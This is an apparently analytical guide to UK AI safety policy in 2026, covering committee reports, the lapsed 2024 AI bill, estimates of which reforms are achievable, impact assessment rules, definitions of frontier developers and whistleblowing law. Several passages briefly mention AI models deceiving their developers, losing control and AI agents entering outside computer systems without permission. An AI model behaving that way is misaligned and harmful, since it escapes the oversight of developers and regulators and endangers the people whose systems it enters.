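Ministers' unkept promises are useful because somebody in government has already accepted the principle. The main example is the bill on the most powerful models that ministers promised in 2024. Rough records that the promise appeared in both Labour's manifesto and the King's Speech, and that the government has not kept it. The power over illegal AI-generated content did become law, as section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but ministers had not used it by mid-October. Ministers tend to promise what is easy to say at the time, and they can narrow a promise later. According to a transcript published by UK Parliament, one witness told a parliamentary inquiry that ministers had described the bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's".

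Foreign laws offer definitions and deadlines that legislators have already debated. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. An Illinois law covers the use of AI in employment, and since January 2026 has banned employers from using it in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants.

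A company that already reports to authorities in California or the EU will find it hard to claim that it can't report to the UK government. But the Californian and EU laws are biased towards what their own legislatures could pass and their own officials could enforce. California's law counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. It has a separate category for models that deceive their developers, but a British copy of the law might still fail to cover much of what happened in the attack on Hugging Face. The EU law relies on a central AI Office, and Britain has no equivalent.

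Incident investigations show which safeguards failed in practice. After the Hugging Face attack, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought them adequate. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), is a good example of checking existing law by asking a minister to describe it. Investigations are biased towards failures that somebody noticed and disclosed. A list based only on the incidents of 2026 would be full of measures against hacking and probably leave out measures for DNA suppliers.

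AISI's publications are the best public British source on what models can do, but they are weighted towards dangers that its staff can measure in a test. They also leave things out, so the lack of a published result doesn't mean that AISI hasn't tested a model. When an MP or peer asked in January 2026 whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

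Select committees are biased towards new laws, partly because their members don't have to find the money, officials or parliamentary time for them. The committees also disagree with one another. In February 2024 a Lords committee concluded that British policy had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety", according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The twelve "challenges" the Commons science committee identified in 2023 included bias, copyright and jobs. By late 2026 MPs on the business committee had different concerns.

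### Guardrails for growth

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November 2026, five weeks after opening its inquiry. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first session, where former OpenAI and Anthropic employees gave evidence, followed by representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then AISI and senior officials. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government had "still not decided how or when it will act". The report also uses evidence from the committee's earlier inquiry into AI and work.

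The former employees described commercial pressures, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can stop staff raising concerns. They had left over safety, so they may not be typical, but they had seen practices that outsiders can't. The developers said they would not release unsafe models, but the Society for Computers and Law (SCL) reports that the evidence showed companies using different safety thresholds and judging for themselves whether their models meet them. This is the committee's best argument for a law, because two companies could find the same dangerous capability and make opposite decisions, and nobody in Britain could overrule either of them.

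The committee's economic argument is weaker. The committee uses OECD estimates to calculate that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that people won't adopt AI they don't trust. But that figure is the top of a wide range, and it estimates what AI might add to the economy rather than the effect of regulation.

The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards:

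1. Government has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. The state has no legal right of access to models.
3. Developers don't have to let anyone independent verify their safety claims.
4. Controls on training, testing and use inside the companies are too weak.
5. Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They don't have to report incidents and near misses.
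7. Nobody has adequate powers to restrict or halt an unsafe system.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. Liability is unclear, and people who suffer harm lack good routes to redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The paper proposes five approaches and argues that none is enough alone. They are targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It recommends an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would advise them on the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules, with powers over testing, training and release.

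One recommendation is already close to a policy change. The committee asks ministers to publish their objectives for Britain's G20 presidency within three months, with negotiating priorities, responsible ministers and milestones. Ministers need no new power to do this, and anyone will be able to check by 18 February 2027 whether they have done it.

The government's reply to the whole report is due in mid-January. Burnham's statement of 30 November overlaps with the report. According to 10 Downing Street's description, two of the four "guardrails" he set out are prompt incident reporting and independent checks on developers. But he proposed them as terms of an international agreement, and the committee had warned that international talks must not delay safeguards at home.

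### The human rights committee's wider bill

Two months earlier, another committee had also called for an AI bill and a new regulator, but with a much wider scope. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, facial recognition in public places and software that flags workers for discipline. The committee of MPs and peers began its inquiry in July 2025, held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. Its inquiry was longer than the business committee's, but it finished taking evidence before many of the year's most prominent developments.

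The human rights committee's main complaint is that British law mostly applies to whoever uses an AI system, which lets the developer pass on responsibility for faults that only the developer could have prevented. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for both developers and users, and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions. The committee would also ban subliminal techniques and set stricter requirements for riskier systems. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* adds that a single regulator would oversee AI firms, set codes of practice and impose sanctions.

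At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Regulators told a committee of MPs that they needed more money as well as powers, and a new body would not solve that problem by itself. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, raise the familiar objection that a single regulator would lack specialist knowledge of each sector. In June, a former minister from the government that founded AISI also opposed a single regulator and preferred to have existing ones apply common principles, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

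These objections are much weaker against the business committee's regulator, which would concentrate on high-risk systems and their developers, a job that no sectoral regulator has. The business committee's list is therefore the better starting point for frontier AI, while the human rights committee's work on responsibility is useful for the ninth gap, liability. The two committees agree that voluntary cooperation with AISI is not enough, but they disagree about what the new regulator should cover, and a minister who wants to wait can point to that disagreement.

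The government's reply to the human rights committee's report was due by 14 November. Any reply is worth reading before borrowing from the report, because a recommendation that ministers have just rejected needs a new argument.

### Turning a gap into a decision

The sixth gap, incident reporting, is still too broad for a minister to decide on. A narrower version might read: "By December 2027, the AI minister should introduce a bill requiring frontier developers to tell AISI within 72 hours if one of their agents enters an outside computer system without permission, whether or not it does damage." The final words cover near misses, which the existing cyber regulations leave out. Officials could then object to specifics, for instance that 72 hours is too short or that the reports should go to the National Cyber Security Centre.

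Work on the first gap, on unacceptable harms, can start without a new law. By 31 March 2027, Narayan could publish which kinds of AISI test result on biological weapons the government would treat as an unacceptable risk. In 2024 the Commons science committee asked for a similar statement of which model capabilities or other criteria would trigger a decision to legislate, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Officials may worry that developers would train their models to score just below a published threshold. Narayan could reduce that risk by keeping the test questions secret.

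The business department could address irreversible releases by attaching a condition to the support it gives companies. From April 2027, it could require any company that accepts Sovereign AI investment or public research computing to give AISI 30 days' notice before publishing the parameters of a frontier model. This would not apply to the Chinese developers whose open-weight models worry the committee, and a proposer should admit that at the outset.

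Some recommendations give ministers nothing specific to decide. The business committee asks for "a clear strategy" on how existing and new laws will work together. A minister could accept this and publish a 40-page strategy next year without closing any of the gaps. It would be better to ask the AI Cabinet Committee to name, by a fixed date, the department responsible for each of the ten gaps. Other recommendations are addressed to nobody. The business committee says regulation "will need to become more flexible" without saying which officials should act or what they should do.

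Duplicating existing law is a more embarrassing mistake, because a department's lawyers will notice it at once. The committee's call to criminalise misuse of AI risks this, since making a biological weapon is already a crime and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 already covers hacking. Existing law may not cover people who make misuse easier, such as someone who removes the safeguards from a model and sells it without knowing what any buyer intends. A proposal for a new offence should start with that seller and explain why existing laws on assisting crime would not cover the sale.

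## Judging which changes can be achieved

A good list has more proposals than anyone has time to pursue. Choosing among them means estimating tractability, which is how much a given effort raises the chance that government adopts a policy change and carries it out. Tractability depends partly on who makes the effort. In six months, a former Treasury official may be able to help AISI win a bigger budget, while a group of technical researchers might do better to work on defining a near miss.

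Important changes are not always tractable. An international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks) might matter more than any other proposal in this field, but two people working on it in London for six months would barely make it more likely.

A change can also be popular without being achievable. In September 2025 City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported YouGov polling in which 95 per cent of people wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI and 90 per cent wanted developers to get approval before training frontier models. Three-quarters backed statutory powers for AISI. None of this was law by early December 2026. Majorities that large suggest that few people object to an idea, but they don't suggest that many people would change their vote over it. Support in Parliament can be just as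 easy to give. More than 100 parliamentarians had called for tighter rules by December 2025, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, and the King's Speech five months later contained no AI bill. An MP gives up nothing by signing a statement, but a minister who brings in a bill uses parliamentary time that a colleague wanted.

### Questions to ask of each candidate

**Is there a power or a bill to carry the proposal?** If no existing power will do, the proposal has to fit a bill that ministers already plan, or wait. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists 37 bills for the current session, three of them drafts. None is an AI bill, but a few are related. *King's Speech 2026* (Mondaq, 2026) points to the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies try out new products, including AI, under controlled conditions. A requirement that companies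 testing AI agents in this way report failures to AISI might fit in that bill, but a power to halt the training of a model would not.

**Who must agree, and who can block it?** People outside Britain may be able to block a change. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit, reports that the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models until American officials had judged them secure. AISI got access again in October after Narayan lobbied for it. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A list of possible obstacles to AISI's testing that covered only ministers, MPs and the Treasury would have missed the US government.

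**What does it cost?** The estimate for a proposal should cover the third year as well as the first. Burnham scrapped the national digital identity scheme in his first week and put the money towards a tax cut on electricity bills. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that a former minister, Darren Jones, then revealed that nobody had ever costed the scheme. A new prime minister looking for savings will find an uncosted scheme easy to cancel.

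**Does the responsible body have the staff?** AISI is well funded for a research organisation. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, via WSOC-TV, 2026) puts its American counterpart's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million for AISI. But AISI hired people to test models. If Parliament required it to receive incident reports at any hour and investigate them, AISI would need duty officers, investigators and lawyers, and finding them might take a year.

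**Would it happen anyway?** On 12 October Narayan announced that amendments to the cyber bill would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A group that started campaigning the next day for mandatory incident reporting could not fairly claim credit if the requirement became law, but it could still do useful work on the details, such as which companies have to report.

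**Would it survive a change of minister?** The digital identity scheme did not outlast Starmer's premiership. AISI began under Sunak and has survived two changes of prime minister, though it has been renamed. It has staff, a budget and test results that ministers like to quote. A commitment in a speech has none of these, and the next minister can drop it without announcing it.

### Policy windows and the record of lobbying

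The answers to these questions can change quickly, and the American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he carried out 247 interviews over four years in the late 1970s with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and others who worked on health and transport in Washington. He wanted to know why government takes up some subjects and ignores others that seem just as serious.

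Kingdon describes three streams that run largely independently. In one, officials come to see a condition as a problem, often because of a crisis or a change in a statistic. In another, specialists work on proposals for years, discarding those that are impractical, too expensive or at odds with their values. The third is politics, including elections, changes of minister and the public mood. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change gives people a chance to attach a proposal to it. Supporters of the proposal have usually been looking for a problem it could solve for some time.

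Windows can close when people feel they have dealt with the problem or have tried and failed, the event that caused the alarm fades, the officials who cared move on, or nobody has a workable proposal ready. The attacks by AI agents, the cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and AISI's letter opened a window in the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen as an issue since July.

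Kingdon's account explains the past better than it predicts the future, since he does not say how long a window will last. It is also based on the US, where individual members of Congress have much more control over legislation than British MPs do. In Britain, a window for a new law is of little use unless ministers want to use it. But his observation that proposals come before windows applies just as well in Britain, where officials with a fortnight to draft an amendment will look for an existing proposal.

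Research on lobbying gives a rough idea of the odds of changing policy. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington. On about 60 per cent of them, policy did not change over roughly four years. Groups defending existing policy had a large advantage, and the side with more money won only slightly more often, partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side. The changes that did happen tended to be large. The odds for an outside group are worse than these figures suggest, because some changes would have happened without any particular lobbyist, and some went against the people who had asked for change.

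Meg Russell and Daniel Gover studied more than 4,000 amendments to 12 British bills for *Legislation at Westminster* (2017). Ministers' amendments nearly always passed and other people's nearly always failed, but most of the ministers' substantial amendments responded to points that MPs or peers had already raised. An outside group can therefore lose every vote on its own amendment and still get much of what it wanted later, through a minister's amendment. This makes success hard to count, and campaigners can easily exaggerate it.

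A sensible starting estimate is that a new law ministers don't yet support has a few per cent chance of passing each year. The estimate should be much higher for a change that a sympathetic minister already has the power to make.

### Four candidates compared

The following formula combines these judgements:

Value of effort = (chance of adoption with the effort − chance without it) × chance it works once adopted × benefit

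The part in brackets is the difference the effort makes to adoption. An adopted measure can still fail because nobody carries it out properly, or because developers find a way round it. The benefit is how much good the measure would do if it worked.

The first candidate is a whistleblowing order to protect staff at AI companies who report dangers from frontier models to AISI. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report certain dangers or wrongdoing to a body on an official list, and the business secretary can add AISI to that list by order. This would be cheap and need no new Act, but it would mostly help people who work in Britain, and AISI could not force a company to act on the reports.

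Statutory model access would require developers to let AISI test their models before release. It would need an Act or an amendment to a bill, and American companies and officials might resist it. Ministers have left the option open, but Narayan told Reuters in August that he did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*.

A power to pause would let ministers order a developer to stop training, releasing or running a dangerous model. In September the government rejected a narrower "last resort" power to switch off AI models in an emergency. A spokesperson argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to Al Bayan's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "مفتاح الطوارئ" لإيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي*. This is reason to doubt that ministers would adopt a power to pause, or that it would work.

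More money for AISI needs no new law. But the Budget has already put an unspecified part of £500 million towards testing frontier models, so AISI may well get an increase even if no one campaigns for it.

The figures below are illustrative guesses. They show each candidate's chance of adoption by the end of 2028, assuming two people work on it for six months, and its benefit on a scale where a working power to pause scores 100. Ranges are in brackets.

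| Candidate | Chance without the effort | Chance with it | Chance it works | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory model access | 15% | 20% (17–23%) | 60% (40–80%) | 50 (30–70) | 1.5 (0.2–4.5) |
| Whistleblowing order | 10% | 35% (25–45%) | 50% (30–70%) | 10 (5–15) | 1.25 (0.2–3.7) |
| More money for AISI | 60% | 70% (65–75%) | 70% (50–90%) | 15 (10–20) | 1.05 (0.3–2.7) |
| Power to pause | 2% | 3% (2.5–5%) | 30% (10–50%) | 100 | 0.3 (0.05–1.5) |

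Model access ranks first because its benefit is large, even though the effort raises its chance of happening by only five percentage points. More money for AISI is by far the most likely change, but it ranks third because it would probably happen anyway. The power to pause ranks last, although it would do the most good.

Small changes in the estimates would alter that order. If the effort raised the chance of statutory access to 18 per cent instead of 20, its value would fall to 0.9 and it would drop to third place. Nobody can estimate a chance like this to within two percentage points. A disaster could change the table much more. If ministers wanted a power to pause after one, and the same six months' work raised its chance by six points instead of one, its value would be 1.8 and it would come first.

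The formula is most useful for showing which assumption to check next. Here, a phone call to the business department might settle whether the order could name AISI, which would be more useful than another hour adjusting the percentages. If one campaign takes twice as much work as another, its value should be halved before the two are compared. The benefit can be negative, for example if a badly drafted access law led developers to withhold safer models from British hospitals.

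### The AI bill promised in 2024

The bill that Labour promised in 2024 is a good test of these questions, because at the time it looked likely to pass.

The Conservatives had decided not to legislate. In its white paper of March 2023, quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, the government said it would be "premature" to regulate the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Existing regulators would deal with how people used AI. Sunak then became worried enough about frontier AI to host an international summit on its safety at Bletchley Park that November, but he said beforehand that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The King's Speech a few days after the summit contained no AI bill, and Research Professional News' *Government official admits there will be no AI bill* reported that none was planned. In December the technology secretary, Michelle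 Donelan, told MPs that the government wanted to understand the technology better first, according to Computer Weekly's *No UK AI legislation until timing is right, says Donelan*. By February 2024 ministers accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems, but still proposed none.

Labour made firmer proposals. That same month its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, promised to replace the developers' voluntary commitments with "a statutory code" requiring them to share their test data, as Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* reported. The party's manifesto then promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

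Labour won the election in July 2024, and the promise immediately became vaguer. In the King's Speech the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", wording that Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, calls "somewhat more tentative". The law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* that neither the speech nor its briefing notes explained what the legislation would contain. Kyle, now technology secretary, said on 26 July that the government remained committed to the legislation, according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025).

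Behind the vague wording was quite a specific plan for a short bill that would make companies submit their large language models to AISI for testing. People in the party expected the bill before Christmas, but it did not appear. In January 2025 Starmer wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". Three Labour sources then said the bill would be delayed until the summer at the earliest, because ministers were worried about Trump's opposition to regulation and losing American investment, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. In March Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) linked the delay to Britain's refusal, alongside the United States, to sign the Paris AI summit declaration.

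TechMarketView (2025) reported that Kyle had dropped the short bill in June 2025 in favour of a "comprehensive" one that would also cover copyright. The new bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* said might not come until May 2026. A bill about testing a few companies' models now also had to settle a bitter dispute between AI developers and the musicians, writers and film-makers whose work the developers used.

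After that, ministers mostly avoided the subject. Later in June the minister Chris Bryant told an MP that the government would introduce its proposals "as soon as we have" them, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Legislative Proposals* (2025). Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records that in November a minister told the Lords he could not confirm the timing of any bill. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour supporter of the bill blamed "competing priorities". According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan said in a written answer in January 2026 that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, a position close to that of the Conservatives in 2023. Ministers had also talked of a consultation, but Computer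 Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) complained in the spring that there was still no sign of it.

The King's Speech of May 2026 left out the bill, and the plan for compulsory testing before release lapsed with it. Burnham did not immediately revive it. By September a Labour backbencher, Alex Sobel, had introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, but it was unlikely to get far without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. At Labour's conference Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese reports. By early December the government had still not introduced a bill.

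### Which questions would have predicted this

Checking whether a bill existed to carry the change would have given the earliest warning. The King's Speech of July 2024 also announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had a name and a stated purpose, and ministers introduced it 16 months later. The AI legislation had neither a title nor any published contents. Ministers may still fail to introduce a named bill. Full Fact's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) lists three others from 2024 that they had not introduced by the end of the session, on energy independence, conversion practices, and racial and disability equality. Two of those three returned in the King's Speech of May 2026, but the AI legislation did not.

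Asking who could block the bill would have helped most after Trump won the American election in November 2024. In July 2024 a sensible forecaster might have given the bill a better than even chance, because the government had promised it in its manifesto, had a large majority and included a minister who had argued for it in opposition. There was already reason for caution, since American companies might take their investment elsewhere. By March 2025 the forecaster should have lowered the estimate sharply, and should have lowered it again in June, when another group objected over copyright.

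The other questions would have been less useful. The testing would have been cheap by government standards, and AISI already had people who could do it. Both delays happened under Kyle, who had promised the law, so the change of minister doesn't explain them. Asking whether the bill would happen anyway could have misled people, because anyone who trusted the manifesto had reason to think their help was unnecessary.

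This is only one case, and warning signs are easy to find once the outcome is known. The same questions might have predicted failure for bills that passed. But they would still have been worth asking again each time the facts changed. A campaigner who asked them again in June 2025 would have had five months to prepare an amendment to the cyber bill before ministers introduced it, instead of waiting for an AI bill that never came.

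### Does this lower ambition?

One objection to choosing proposals by how achievable they are is that people will keep asking for weak ones. Ministers readily agree to proposals that require little of them and annoy nobody, and a campaign that wants to show its funders a success will be tempted to ask for those.

Recent history gives this objection some support. In 2023 and 2024 governments asked developers for voluntary commitments because those were what they could get. AISI's access to models still depends on these commitments, and AISI said in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A small success can also end the chance of further change if it lets ministers feel they have dealt with the problem. And if policy tends to change a lot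 when it changes at all, as Baumgartner and his colleagues found, a campaign that has prepared only a small proposal may waste its best opportunity.

Estimates of what is achievable also rely too heavily on current politics. In July, few people would have predicted that Burnham would warn MPs in November about AI that builds its own successors.

The usual argument for a small power is that government can extend it later. AISI is the best example. It began in 2023 as a £100 million taskforce whose purpose included building Britain's own AI capabilities. Sunak turned it towards safety, and three years later a letter from its directors helped to change a prime minister's mind. The present bill would also extend the 2018 cyber rules to more services and suppliers, though this has taken eight years.

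Small measures create an opportunity to go further, but someone still has to act on it. AISI's funding and influence have grown, but its legal powers have not. Three years of good work did not lead ministers to give it a right to test models. Parliament granted a power over illegal AI-generated content in 2026, but it was still unused months later.

There is less evidence that ambitious demands make moderate ones easier to win. In 2025, ControlAI's campaign against superintelligence attracted a lot of support in Parliament, but ministers moved further away from legislation. The campaign may have prepared MPs to take the cyber attack and AISI's letter seriously when they came in November, but that is hard to prove.

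The objection is a good reason to spend some effort on proposals that score badly today, particularly on drafting them, which takes little work and can be done years before there is a chance to adopt them. It is also a reason to prefer small measures that later policy can build on. A whistleblowing order would put AISI on a statutory list and give it a reason to hire investigators. A later Act could then give those investigators stronger powers. By contrast, a one-year grant for a testing project might produce an excellent report but nothing else that lasts.

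## Writing a proposal that officials can adopt

An official who likes an outside proposal still has to turn it into advice that a minister can sign. If the proposal leaves something out, the official must find the answer or guess it, and a busy official may move on to another proposal. The whistleblowing order, one of the four candidates compared above, is a good worked example because it is small enough to set out in full.

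### What a complete proposal contains

A proposal should start with the problem, which is easy to confuse with the lack of a remedy. "AI staff have no protected route to AISI" describes a missing remedy. The problem is that someone who knows about a danger may keep quiet for fear of losing their job, so ministers hear about it too late. Government departments make similar mistakes. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), an independent body that reviews the analysis behind new regulations, found in its *Planning Committees Final Opinion* (2026) that one department had presented some of its objectives as problems.

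Evidence comes next, and the best British evidence for this proposal is the former employees' testimony to the business committee. American evidence includes Senator Grassley's 2024 letter to OpenAI, which, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, raised concerns that the company's non-disclosure agreements might hinder whistleblowing. *Panel highlights growing need for whistleblower protections amid AI boom*, in Whistleblower Network News, includes a campaigner's claim that at least 70 per cent of tech workers have to sign such agreements. That claim is much weaker evidence because it doesn't show how many of the agreements ever stopped anyone from reporting a danger.

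The official also needs to see the alternatives, including doing nothing and a measure that needs no law, such as a promise by developers not to punish staff who contact AISI. For the preferred option, the proposal should name the section of the Act that gives the minister the power to make the rule. It should explain whom the rule covers, what its terms mean and what happens to anyone who breaks it. It should also give separate figures for government costs, business costs and staffing.

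Many proposals written in London leave out the rest of the United Kingdom. Employment law is the same in England, Scotland and Wales, but Northern Ireland makes its own and has a separate list of bodies that whistleblowers can report to. Each of the four nations also has its own health service. By convention, ministers ask a devolved legislature for consent before Westminster changes the law on a subject that legislature controls, which can add months.

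A minister who introduces a bill must also state whether it is compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. A whistleblowing law supports freedom of expression but may expose private information or trade secrets. Trade agreements matter more for other AI proposals, because several that Britain has signed limit when it can make a foreign company hand over source code. Finally, the proposal needs a review date and something to measure by then, such as how many reports AISI received and what it did about them.

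### The Green Book and impact assessments

Officials weigh costs and benefits using the method in the Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, which departments must follow for significant public spending and should also use for regulation. They first explain why government needs to act and set objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-limited. They then draw up a long list of options, cut it to a short list, compare those in detail and recommend one. The short list always includes "business as usual" as a baseline for the other options, even though it normally fails to meet the objectives.

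AI safety measures are hard to value because nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a disaster that has never happened. The Green Book offers two ways round this. Officials can compare options on cost alone when they can't express the benefits in money. They can also calculate a switching value, which is the value an assumption would have to take for an option to become poor value for money. Suppose a measure costs £500,000 a year and a serious AI accident would cost the country £1 billion. The measure pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an accident by more than 1 in 2,000. A minister can judge whether that reduction is plausible without anyone claiming to know the true chance. Officials must also allow for over-optimism by raising cost estimates and lowering benefit estimates, so a proposer who has already done this will seem more credible.

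Rules that impose legal requirements on businesses go through a further process. According to *Measures that require scrutiny by the Regulatory Policy Committee*, this process does not cover taxes, procurement or grants, so it does not apply to a condition in a government AI contract. The main threshold is a cost or saving to businesses of £10 million a year. Officials measure this as the "equivalent annual net direct cost to business", roughly the average yearly cost that falls directly on businesses, minus their direct savings.

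Above the threshold, the department writes an early options assessment, sends it to the RPC and later produces a final impact assessment for Parliament. Below it, officials can write a shorter "de minimis" assessment, as the Food Standards Agency's *Impact / De Minimis Assessments* explains. Sources differ slightly on bills. *Sending an options assessment to the Regulatory Policy Committee for scrutiny*, official guidance last updated in March 2025, mentions only the £10 million exception, but the OECD's *United Kingdom* describes a full assessment for primary legislation as well. Anyone proposing a bill should ask the department's Better Regulation Unit which rule applies.

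The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) rates an options assessment as fit or not fit for purpose. It looks at the reasons for acting, the range of options, the effect on small businesses and the case for the preferred option. It can also give a red rating for weak treatment of competition, according to its paper *How the Better Regulation Framework promotes competition to deliver affordable prices* (2026). This matters for AI because a licence that costs £20 million would be a minor burden for Google but might put a British start-up out of business.

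Extending a rule to more businesses can push its cost over the threshold for a full assessment. If ten developers each spend £300,000 a year on reporting incidents, the total is £3 million. If ministers extend the duty to 2,000 businesses that use AI agents, at £8,000 each, the extension adds £16 million and takes the proposal over the threshold.

### Deciding which developers a rule covers

There are four common ways to define a frontier developer, each with a different weakness: by the computing power used in training, by revenue, by what its models can do, or by name.

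**Training compute.** The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's frontier law uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the EU's threshold.

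This gap has already appeared in practice. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters at a time, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. That was a third of the EU threshold, yet the company used it to build R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 in early 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, and California's threshold would no longer cover it.

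California places its heaviest duties only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This spares small companies, but it can be slow to cover a fast-growing one. A developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would not meet the test until January 2028. A laboratory funded by investors and with no sales would never meet it, even if its models were very dangerous.

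Measured capability is closest to what ministers care about, but test scores are noisy. Suppose a rule covers any model that solves at least 50 out of 100 hacking tasks. A model that solves 55 per cent of these tasks on average has about a 13 per cent chance of scoring below 50. If its developer could try three fresh sets of tasks and report the lowest score, the model would escape the rule about 35 per cent of the time. Better software tools could also raise the model's score after release, and nobody knows whether the rule applies to a model until someone has tested it.

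A list of named companies is clear and easy to apply, but it quickly goes out of date. One written in January 2023 would have left out xAI and DeepSeek, which both started later that year. Companies can also merge, or move the work to a subsidiary that isn't on the list. A bill that singles out particular companies may have to go through a slower procedure that lets them petition against it.

For most duties, combining a compute threshold with case-by-case designation would work best. Any developer that plans to exceed a fairly low threshold would notify a public body, which could then designate the developers whose models seem dangerous, whatever their revenue. Ministers could update the threshold by regulations. The main drawback is delay. In 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority took about nine months to designate Google under a similar scheme for large digital firms, and a frontier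 model may be out of date by then. An AI scheme would need a much shorter deadline. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) will also expect an explanation of why a simpler rule wouldn't be enough. Its *RPC opinion collective redundancy options assessment* (2026) asked a department to explain more clearly the trade-offs between a fixed threshold and a tiered one.

A whistleblowing law can avoid most of this by covering workers according to the danger they report. An engineer worried about a model may not know how many calculations went into training it, and her protection shouldn't depend on that number.

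### What whistleblowing law protects now

Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, an employer may not dismiss or mistreat someone for making a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, sexual harassment, or the deliberate concealment of any of these. A worker who turns out to be mistaken can still be protected.

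Protection also depends on whom the worker tells. Telling the employer or a lawyer is simplest. A worker can also go to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator, but must then reasonably believe that the matter is within that body's remit and that the information is substantially true. The government's *Whistleblowing* guidance of April 2026 explains that reports to the media qualify only in limited circumstances. The Act also cancels any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. A contract can therefore lawfully prevent only disclosures that the Act doesn't protect, but a worker who doesn't know this may stay quiet anyway.

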